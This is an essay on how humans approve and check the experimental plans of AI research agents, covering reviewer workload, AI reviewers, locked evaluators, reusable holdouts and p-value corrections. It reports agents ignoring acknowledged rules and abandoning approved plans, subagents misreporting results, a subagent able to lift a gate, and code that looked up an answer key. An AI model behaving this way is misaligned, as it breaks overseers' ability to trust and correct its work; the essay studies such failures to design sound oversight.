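An approval is nominal if the approver would have signed any plan. Hashes and protected logs can show whether an agent kept to its approved plan, but not whether the approver would have turned down a bad one.

A person who approves a plan in advance has to judge the method without knowing which result it will favour. Suppose the study lead in the "I don't know" experiment must decide whether to score each model's last checkpoint or the one that did best on a validation set. Before the runs, she can't tell which choice will make the new training method look better. If she decided after seeing the results, she could tell, and that choice would probably seem more sensible to her. An approved plan also lets everyone compare the finished study with what was agreed. If the plan lists seeds 1 to 10 and the report covers seeds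 4 to 13, anyone can see the discrepancy without having to establish what the agent intended.

A plan that nobody read still provides that text. But when approval is nominal, nobody has judged the plan, so a badly designed experiment goes ahead, and the signature may make later readers less suspicious of it.

### What a real decision requires

An approver makes a real decision only if she understands the plan, has time to read it, and can refuse it without unacceptable consequences. She must also decide before the resources are used and hear about later changes that could affect the result. GLP protocols and registered reports meet these conditions to different degrees.

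It is easiest to ensure that approvers understand a plan in a registered report, because the editor can choose reviewers who know the subject. A GLP study director is a scientist, but FDA does not expect her to be an expert in every technique. Plans written by agents may be harder to follow than those for registered reports or GLP studies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had to ask their agents to rewrite two papers because the originals were unreadable. Even after the rewrite, one expert called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". An approver can test her understanding by writing down, before she signs, which result would count against the prediction.

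The time needed to read a plan matters more when the experiment is short. A day spent on the protocol adds little to a 28-day rat study, but a 15-minute reading more than doubles the total time for an agent's ten-minute experiment, and the approver will feel pressure to skim.

The reviewer of a registered report loses nothing by rejecting it. Under GLP, the study director works for a laboratory that the sponsor pays, and the sponsor's approver works for a company that wants the study done. Either can send a draft back for correction, but refusing the study would cost their employer money. Similarly, a study lead who refuses an agent's plan may leave rented processors idle overnight. Her company can reduce that cost by keeping a queue of approved plans, so that the agent always has something to run. It should also treat silence as refusal, because approval is nominal if a plan can go ahead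 without a reply. On OSF, for example, a registration takes effect if no administrator replies within 48 hours.

GLP and registered reports both place the approval decision before most of the resources are used. Software can enforce the same order for agents by withholding computing time or equipment until someone approves the plan. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), AI agents ran a physics experiment on a diamond device. A safety agent, rather than a person, had to approve each experiment before it began, and the agents fixed their predictions and acceptance criteria before analysing the target measurements.

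The US version of GLP is weakest on later changes, because the sponsor doesn't have to approve them. A journal hears about changes to a registered report and can withdraw its guarantee of publication. Registered reports therefore come closest to meeting all five conditions, but they do it by making every study wait for reviewers.

### How many plans one person can read

Suppose a company's agents submit 40 plans a day and the study lead needs 15 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take her ten hours. If half the plans later need an amendment that takes five minutes to consider, she needs another hour and 40 minutes. If she can read closely for only four hours a day, the amendments leave her three and a half minutes for each plan.

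Forty plans a day is realistic. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks in about a week. An agent that ran 240 experiments in six days, with a plan for each, would submit 40 plans a day.

The load is much lighter if each plan covers a whole study. The protocol for the "I don't know" experiment covers 32 training runs, so even if the lead spent two hours on it, she would spend less than four minutes per run. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment hosted by the preprint platform alphaXiv, in which agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. Reading one plan per study, at 15 minutes each, would have taken 234 hours in total, or less than seven hours per laboratory on average. People could have managed that, but they could not have approved every experiment inside those studies.

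A company that still has 40 plans a day could take one of several shortcuts. The figures below are based on the same reading times, except that a plan for a whole class of experiments takes 30 minutes to read.

| What the person reads | Daily load | Time | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 plans, 20 amendments | 11 h 40 min | Nothing, if she could keep it up |
| One plan for each class of ten similar experiments | 4 class plans, 20 amendments | 3 h 40 min | Judging each experiment separately |
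| Only changes to the outcomes, exclusions or stopping rules in an approved template | 6 plans, 5 amendments | 1 h 55 min | Seeing any other kind of change |
| A random quarter | 10 plans, 5 amendments | 2 h 55 min | Seeing the other three-quarters before they run |

Approving a class of experiments resembles the umbrella protocols that the FDA has allowed since 1987. This approach works well when the experiments differ only in ways that the plan lists, such as the model or the language of the questions. But if a class contains ten experiments, an agent could run them all and report only the best. With a 5% threshold for each test, this would raise the false-positive rate to about 40% if the tests were independent. The class plan therefore has to require a report on all ten and a stricter threshold for claiming that any one of them succeeded. An error in the class plan will also affect every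 experiment in the class.

Sending only certain changes to a person for approval saves the most time. Those changes should include the statistical analysis as well as outcomes, exclusions and stopping rules, because when Claesen and colleagues checked preregistered psychology studies, the undisclosed departures most often concerned the analysis. Changes to the number of tuning attempts each method gets should also go to a person. Software should detect the changes by comparing each field with the template, because an agent that sorted its own changes could describe an exclusion as data cleaning, and the study lead would never see it.

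Reading a random sample of plans is better at catching a fault the agent repeats than one it makes once. If a person reads a random quarter of the plans, a single plan that gives the baseline too little tuning has a 75% chance of going unread. If eight plans have this fault, the chance that all eight go unread is only 10%. The agent must not know which plans the person will read.

*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes leaving even more to the agents. Those acting as principal investigators compete for computing time through calls for proposals, review and grants, and a human governs by allocating the total. One person could supervise a very large number of agents this way, but she would be approving budgets and could go months without judging any of their methods.

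### Measuring whether approval is routine

A high approval rate does not prove that approval is nominal. Someone who accepts 98% of an agent's plans may be careless, or nearly all the plans may be good. Finding out which is true requires knowing what that person does with a bad plan.

Medical journals have tested human reviewers by inserting errors into papers. On average, the reviewers found about two of eight errors in one test and fewer than three of nine in another, even though they were reading finished papers and their job was to look for faults. An approver with 15 minutes and a queue of plans could easily do worse. She may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking, especially if the agent's previous plans were sound.

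Human decisions about research are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. These approvals were unreliable but still more than nominal, because the verdicts depended partly on the papers. An agent has more reason to write a good plan for an approver who is sometimes wrong than for one who approves everything.

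A company could measure its own approvers by planting plans with a known flaw, such as an untuned baseline. Reviewing two a day would take the study lead half an hour, and she would see 20 in ten working days. If she caught five, her estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. That is imprecise but enough to show that she misses at least half. The company would also need to count how often she refuses sound plans, since someone who refused a quarter of all plans at random would get the same score. The software would have to keep any planted plans she approved from running.

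### Approved plans that agents ignore

Even a careful approval achieves little if the agent then doesn't follow the plan. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

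The agents had explicit rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, how often to get outside reviews, and how long the paper could be. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and later ignored them. Each agent had a credit for one paid review from an AI reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions when the software condensed their working memory during the long runs.

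The personas agent also abandoned its own plan to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some positive results, dropped the other two, and finished exploring after five hours. A person who had approved that plan would have approved a comparison that never took place.

Kirgis and colleagues used a gate to stop the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours, but they let a subagent, a helper that the main agent can start, lift the gate by rating the exploration as sufficient. The gate was a weak form of approval because the subagent had no independent reason to refuse.

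David Africa, one of the authors who graded the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". This is one expert's opinion of one paper, and he knew that an AI had written it. But Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, although seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and replace them with negative ones. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

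These findings are compatible with Africa's complaint. An agent can honestly choose each experiment based on the last one and still leave a reader unable to tell which claims it set out to test. Gelman and Loken made the same point about people. An enforced plan would have helped here even though nobody was cheating.

Other agents often depart from their plans too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counted cases where the work done differed from the plan or the paper. Some agents named a baseline in the plan but left it out of the code, or specified an ablation (a test that removes one component to see whether it matters) but never ran it. The rate was 17.9% for Claude Code, 20.5% for Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code. At those rates, between 7 and 13 of the company's 40 plans a day would not match the work done.

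Reminding the agent of its instructions may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that reread the instructions at every turn. That agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding, but it showed nearly all the same failures and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The study had only five runs, including two pilots, which is too few to estimate how often agents drift from their instructions.

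Many of the broken rules were simple enough for software to enforce. A program can count pages, withhold the second stage of computing time until the planned hours of exploration have passed, and compare the baselines in the plan with those in the run log. If a baseline is missing from the log, the program can withhold the test scores until a person approves an amendment. The approver's decision then affects the experiment even if the agent has forgotten it.

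### Plans reviewed by other AI systems

Other AI systems could read all 40 plans in minutes. In the alphaXiv experiment, one laboratory's agents founded their own journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that price, reviewing 40 plans a day would cost about $1.50.

AI reviewers have also become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on papers that evaluate public policies, each with one known error. By July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. That figure does not count false alarms, but a test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does. The test used 50 claims from an AI research system, half of them altered to inflate the results. An auditing agent with access to the records of the work scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that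 combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its accusations that were right.

An AI reviewer can also compare a report with its plan. In one of Fujimura's runs, the draft led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. A reviewer from another model family objected, and the agent added the missing conditions. Nobody reviewed the final version, so the agent could finish without the reviewer's approval.

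All of these reviewers examined completed work, often with its code or logs. A reviewer of a plan has only text, and the alphaXiv experiment suggests that having only text is a serious disadvantage. Some 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, took part between 19 August and 12 November 2026. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), they also criticised one another's experimental plans, but the measurements Maier describes are of finished papers.

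The agent journal's referees, who read only the text, spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the weakness. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their objections were close to nominal because they depended so little on whether the authors had dealt with the problem.

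Results were better when agents ran code. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' own data. The major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. Many of the criticisms were therefore right, but the right ones could not be identified by reading alone. Separately, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each; one program looked up the answer key.

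A text-only reviewer would therefore be a poor filter for a busy study lead. Suppose 4 of the 40 plans are flawed, and the reviewer flags 11 in 16 of the flawed plans and 10 in 16 of the sound ones. The lead would have about 25 flagged plans to read, which would take more than six hours. About 11% of them would be flawed, compared with 10% of all plans, and the reviewer would usually miss at least one flawed plan. This is a pessimistic case, because the corrected drafts still had a weakness to object to and a sound plan might not.

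The alphaXiv results should be read with some caution because the experiment's paper, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff intervened, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới (2026).

Other evidence counts against relying on automated approval. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites a study in which experts reviewed ten AI-written papers that an automated pipeline had accepted, and 59% of the experts' reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer made many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, nobody can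 tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws will both miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they run on the same model and share all its blind spots. Maier reports that the alphaXiv agents shared blind spots because so many used the same model families. An agent's plan should therefore go to a reviewer built on a different company's model, although models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

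An AI reviewer can also test part of a plan by running it before the experiment starts. It could run the planned analysis code on 1,000 simulated datasets with no effect and count how often the decision rule returns "supported". If the plan specifies a 5% false-positive rate and the count is 120 instead of about 50, the plan has a fault that the study lead might never have noticed. The reviewer could then simulate an effect of the predicted size to check whether the experiment is large enough to detect it.

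She can't learn from simulation whether the question is worth asking or whether "false statement" means what a customer would expect. Those judgements are few enough for a person to make properly, one study at a time. The AI reviewer's report can go to her with the plan, but only her approval should release the computing time. Otherwise the agents could approve their own work, as they could with the 48-hour gate.

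## What if the search itself is the method?

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a small program that has an agent look for better ways to train a language model. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks its score on validation data. It keeps the edit if the score improves; otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. A plan that fixed the training method in advance would defeat the purpose, because the agent is there to find a method nobody has thought of.

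People can still fix everything around the search. *The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an automated project into seven parts and leaves mainly the search to the agent. People set the objective, the agent's instructions and permissions, the budget, the evidence that counts, the checks on a result, and the rule for publishing a claim. It is a position paper with no experiments, but the division helps people decide what to commit to before a search.

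The score needs the most care, because the agent will improve whatever the score measures. He and colleagues warn that an overnight search could make a model worse in several languages for a small gain on a narrow test. So the score, or a separate limit, has to cover whatever must not get worse, as the safeguard on correct answers did in the "I don't know" protocol.

The budget needs a limit because a longer search is more likely to find a high score by luck. The plan should also specify which data the agent may use during the search, and how someone will test the winner on data not used in the search.

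### A locked evaluator in economics

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tried this arrangement on a forecasting problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The data were forecasts of euro-area economic growth by 23 professional forecasters. A simple average of such forecasts is famously hard to beat. In 2019 Diebold and Shin had proposed peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. With its two settings chosen in hindsight, its error was 7% lower than that of the simple average, but the 2019 paper gave no rule for choosing the settings in real time. Shin asked Claude Code to find such a rule.

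The agent worked with four files: written instructions, a forecasting script, an evaluator and a log. It was allowed to edit only the script. Each attempt had four steps.

1. The agent read the log of earlier attempts and rewrote the script.
2. The evaluator ran the script for 65 past forecast dates, giving it only the data available at each date, and calculated the forecast error.
3. If the error had fallen, the agent kept the new script. Otherwise it restored the best one so far.
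4. The agent recorded the attempt, its score and whether it had kept the script, discarded it or seen it crash.

The evaluator is "locked" because software can detect a change to any file except the script and count that attempt as a failure. The holdout was even safer because Shin collected the 2017 to 2025 data only after the searches had ended.

The budget of about 200 attempts per search was looser. Shin explains in the March version of the paper that a control program counted attempts only before it started each new session, so a session already under way could exceed the target. The three searches made 232, 228 and 201 attempts.

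All three beat the simple average in the period they had searched. Two of them still did so on the holdout.

| Method | Error against the simple average, 2000–2016 (search) | 2017–2025 (holdout) | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| Search 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Search 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |
| peLASSO, settings chosen in hindsight | 7% lower | under 1% lower | 4% lower |
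| Average of up to six selected forecasters (2019 paper) | 5% lower | 3% lower | 7% lower |

The search scores alone would have been misleading. Search 3 ranked ahead of Search 1 on those scores, but it did worse than a simple baseline on the holdout. Search 2 kept less than half of its apparent gain, although some of that drop may be because the holdout period was harder to forecast.

The two surviving gains are also uncertain. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and neither gain over the simple average was statistically significant (one-sided p-values of 0.18 for Search 1 and 0.13 for Search 2). Shin warns that these tests have little power. The results are good evidence that a holdout can expose a false improvement, and weaker evidence that the other two improvements are real.

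### What the log adds

According to the log, the agents did not keep to their task. Their instructions were not to combine peLASSO with other methods, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Search 1 switched to weighting forecasters by past performance. Search 2 ranked forecasters and corrected for their recent bias, and this correction accounts for most of its gain on the holdout. Search 3 stayed closest to the original task, but late in the search it blended in another method that improved results on the old data but worsened them on the new data.

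Search 2 made the best discovery by abandoning peLASSO, the method it was supposed to tune, so a strict plan would have prevented that discovery. But Shin had asked for a way to tune peLASSO, and a report that gave only the final error would have hidden the switch to another method. Shin points out that an agent may trade such instructions off against a better score. A program can also check which file an agent edited much more easily than whether the new script still counts as peLASSO.

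A language model's training data may also include information that is missing from its folder. If that data covered the years after 2016, the model could have favoured methods that suit a sudden recession without having access to the holdout. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof.

Shin compares the locked design to an economist's pre-analysis plan with an automatic record of every attempt. Although the protocol has the researcher score the holdout once, it omits an important part of such a plan by not specifying what score will count as success or how to treat unusual years. Leaving out 2020 did not change which of the three searches beat the average, but it reversed the result for another method from the 2019 paper, which was 3% better than the average with 2020 included and 2% worse without it.

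### Why a holdout wears out

Once an agent uses a holdout score to decide what to try next, later methods start to fit the chance features of those particular examples, and the holdout gradually becomes training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly this can happen. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables of random noise and a label chosen by coin flip. No method's true accuracy at predicting the labels could exceed 50%.

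Their simulated analyst looked for variables correlated with the label. She checked each one on the holdout and kept it only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. She then combined the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations by a simple vote. The vote predicted the label correctly more than 63% of the time on the holdout. Chance variation in a holdout of that size has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the result would have been overwhelmingly significant in an ordinary test.

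The analyst used the holdout to discard variables that did not hold up, which looks responsible. But each surviving variable predicted slightly better than chance in the holdout by luck, and a vote of 500 combined those small advantages. If she had tested 10,000 unrelated random predictors and reported the best, its score would have been only about 52%. Basing each step on earlier answers inflated the score far more than the same number of separate attempts would have.

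An agent that keeps or reverts a script after each score also bases its later changes on earlier results. The validation data in AutoResearch and the 2000–2016 forecasts in Shin's study therefore become less reliable as tests as the search continues, so the final check needs other data.

### A holdout that can be used again

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that reveals as little as possible about the holdout. The analyst may use the training data freely but can access the holdout only through the algorithm.

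1. The analyst submits a method, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

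The cut-off for "close" also includes random noise. With a cut-off of about 4 points, an agent whose method scores 81% in training and 79% on the holdout would receive 81%. If the holdout score were 70%, the agent would receive something like 70.6% and lose one unit of budget.

This works because the answers hardly depend on any single holdout example, so the analyst cannot learn the chance patterns she would need to exploit. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing facts about individuals. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on noise using Thresholdout, the false 13-point gain disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

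The formal guarantee requires a very large holdout. Suppose an agent will submit 1,000 methods, and the company wants 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of ten. The paper's theorem then requires a holdout of about 70 million examples. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, and 10,000 examples were enough. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial problem, and an agent might find a way of searching that the weaker settings do not stop. An agent that overfits constantly will also use up its budget quickly.

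A simpler design returns only yes or no. Dwork and colleagues analyse a general version, and one special case is easy to work through. Suppose an agent may submit up to 100 methods. For each one, the holdout program reports only whether it beats the baseline with a p-value below 0.0005, and the search ends at the first yes. Until then every answer is no, so details of the holdout cannot shape the agent's next method. The chance of any false yes is therefore at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, the same as under the Bonferroni correction for 100 tests listed in advance. The drawback is that such a strict threshold will miss small improvements.

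### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

Sometimes there is no holdout, because the agent has already looked at all the data. Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so an experimenter can find out what it would have done with other data. Gunsilius and colleagues, whose agents reported significant findings in data with no effects, propose a correction based on this ability.

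Suppose an agent studies a job-training programme and reports that it raised earnings, with a p-value of 0.03. The correction has five steps.

1. Save the agent's code and its description of the analysis.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the participants and run the saved code on each. Put those with a p-value of 0.03 or less in a "favourable" group and the rest in another.
3. Give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each, using subsamples from both groups.
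4. Record how often the copies choose the same analysis as the original agent.
5. Divide the rate in the favourable group by the overall rate, and multiply the reported p-value by this ratio.

The reported p-value of 0.03 is valid only for an analysis fixed in advance. After a search, the figure needed is how often a result this strong would occur, if the programme did nothing, among the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis. Bayes' rule gives it:

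P(p ≤ 0.03 | chosen) = P(p ≤ 0.03) × P(chosen | p ≤ 0.03) / P(chosen)

If there is no effect, the first term on the right is simply 0.03. The other two terms form the ratio from step 5.

If the programme does nothing, about 30 of 1,000 datasets will give a p-value of 0.03 or less for this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis in 12 of those 30 datasets (40%) and in 188 of the other 970, it chooses it in 200 of the 1,000 overall (20%). The ratio of the two rates is 2, so the corrected p-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. A direct count gives the same answer, since 12 of the 200 datasets on which the agent chose this analysis had a p-value of 0.03 or less.

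If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays at 0.03. If the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks favourable, the corrected p-value is 1 and the result provides no evidence.

In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). Unfavourable results are much more common when there is no effect, so the overall rate was only about 6.5%. The rate in favourable subsamples was 2.42 times the overall rate. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant.

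### What the correction assumes and costs

The prompt must be fixed independently of the data. If a researcher reads the first answer and asks the agent to try a different outcome, the researcher has made part of the selection, and rerunning the agent cannot reproduce that part.

The agent must also behave similarly on small and large samples. The subsamples in most of the experiments contained a tenth of the original participants, and an agent might choose differently when its data are noisier. More reruns would not fix this. Gunsilius and colleagues also had to update the documented sample size, because agents noticed when it did not match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference.

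The correction also assumes that the analysis's p-value would be valid if nobody had selected it, that the people or groups in the data are independent of one another, and that the agent describes its analysis accurately. Agents have given misleading accounts of their own choices, but the correction relies on them only to say which analysis they ran, not why they chose it, and a second model can check their description against the code.

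Under these conditions, the correction worked well. In simulated trials with no effects, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, and 5 of those results were still significant after the correction. On data from three published studies with a fake or shuffled treatment, the correction reduced the rate of significant results from 97% to 6%.

The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a prespecified test detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected the hypothesis of no effect about 50% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. A prespecified test on half of the participants would have detected the two effects about 50% and 86% of the time, so the correction reduced statistical power roughly as much as discarding half the data.

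The method also needs many reruns. The simulations with no effects used 640 for each finding, so at a dollar per rerun, checking one finding would cost $640. Even then, no copy of the agent repeated the original analysis for 19 of the 99 findings, and the method counts such findings as not significant. For a study of the minimum wage, Gunsilius and colleagues ran 3,000 copies. Their correction raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052, so the finding did not pass their cautious test.

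An agent with a narrow task will repeat itself more often than one told to find something interesting. The correction would be useless for a search like Shin's, where three agents with the same instructions produced three different methods. Quarterly growth figures are not independent of one another either.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A researcher can also report every defensible analysis instead of choosing one. To make a specification curve, the researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, such as which outcome to use, whom to exclude and what to control for. The researcher runs every combination and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Four outcomes, three exclusion rules and five sets of controls give 60 estimates. Readers can see whether a finding appears in nearly all the estimates or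 depends on one unusual exclusion rule.

This suits agents, which can run 60 regressions in minutes. But whoever writes the list can still influence the result. Suppose 30 of 40 listed analyses, or 75%, are significant. If someone who dislikes the finding adds 60 variants and only six are significant, the share falls to 36%. If someone who likes it adds 60 near-copies of a significant analysis, it rises to 90%. The data are the same in all three cases, so the list has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

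The same problem affects the m-value, a related measure described by Gunsilius and colleagues. It compares one result with all the analyses considered by agents that were told to adopt different political views. Adding a persona strongly opposed to immigration can make a negative estimate look ordinary, even though the estimate and the data stay the same. In the immigration study, about 12% of 811 analyses were at least as negative as the one GPT-6-Luna chose, so its result was not unusual. That comparison cannot show whether the result is strong evidence against the hypothesis of no effect.

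Agents that correct their own p-values have no fixed list of analyses to correct for. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Fresh copies of the agent, run on subsamples, counted from 6 to 194 analyses. The replay correction gave 0.053 for the same finding. A correction based on how many analyses the agent happened to run can therefore be far too harsh as well as too lenient.

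The analyses in a curve share the same data and tend to be wrong together, so the curve does not come with a single p-value. In a randomised experiment, a researcher can shuffle the treatment labels many times and rerun every analysis each time, to see how often chance alone produces as many significant results. With 60 analyses and 1,000 shuffles, this is feasible if each of the 60,000 runs is a regression, but not if each requires retraining a language model.

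### Choosing between them

| Method | What it guards against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior plan for the whole analysis | Choosing the analysis by its result | Better methods that nobody listed | No freedom to search |
| Locked evaluator and log | Changing the score; hiding attempts | Methods that fit only the search data | Setting up the software |
| Holdout scored once | Mistaking luck in the search data for a real gain | Holdout data unlike the cases that matter | Data the search cannot use |
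| Reusable holdout | Overfitting through repeated checks | Searches that exhaust the budget | A large holdout and less exact answers |
| Replay correction | An agent's choice of analysis by its p-value | Choices made by the person who writes the prompts | Hundreds of reruns and lower power |
| Specification curve | Reporting one convenient analysis | A biased list | Running the whole list |

A complete prior plan requires the fewest resources and has the most power when the researcher already knows what to test. A plan that specified employment as the outcome would have detected the smaller employment effect 79% of the time. A plan that specified psychological distress would have shown no effect, because the simulated programme did not affect distress.

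When nobody knows what to test, the best design is usually a free search followed by one preregistered test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) likewise recommends that scientists form hypotheses on one set of data and confirm them on another before they publish. The company that wants fewer false statements from its language model could work in the same order.

1. Before the search, the study lead registers the score, a limit of 1,000 training methods, the 1,000 development questions the agent may use, and the form of the final test.
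2. The agent searches freely with a locked evaluator and logs every attempt.
3. The lead freezes the winning method and registers its hash, ten new random seeds and the decision rule.
4. The company trains the final models and scores them once on 2,000 questions that nobody has used.

Even if all 1,000 methods are useless, the final test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, because it tests one method on fresh questions. The log lets readers see what the agent tried, but the 5% limit holds even if the count of attempts is wrong.

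The plan also has to cover what happens if the winner fails. If the agent can return with another method and test it on the same questions, the holdout will gradually become a less reliable test. The lead could decide in advance to allow five candidates, require a p-value below 0.01 for each, and tell the agent only whether each one passed.

Fresh data are easy to get in many computational experiments. A company can write more questions or train with new seeds, and a researcher adjusting prompts can wait for the next language model. In these cases there is little reason to rely on a correction, because a new test would give a clearer answer. Replay is more useful when an agent has already analysed the only dataset available, such as a survey from 1994. With either design, the researcher can add a specification curve to show how much the result depends on choices that could reasonably have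 been made differently, provided the plan lists the specifications.

For some questions, the fresh data do not exist yet. Anyone could register the script from Shin's second search today and score it on growth figures published from now on, which no current language model could have been trained on. But collecting another holdout of 36 quarters would take nine years.
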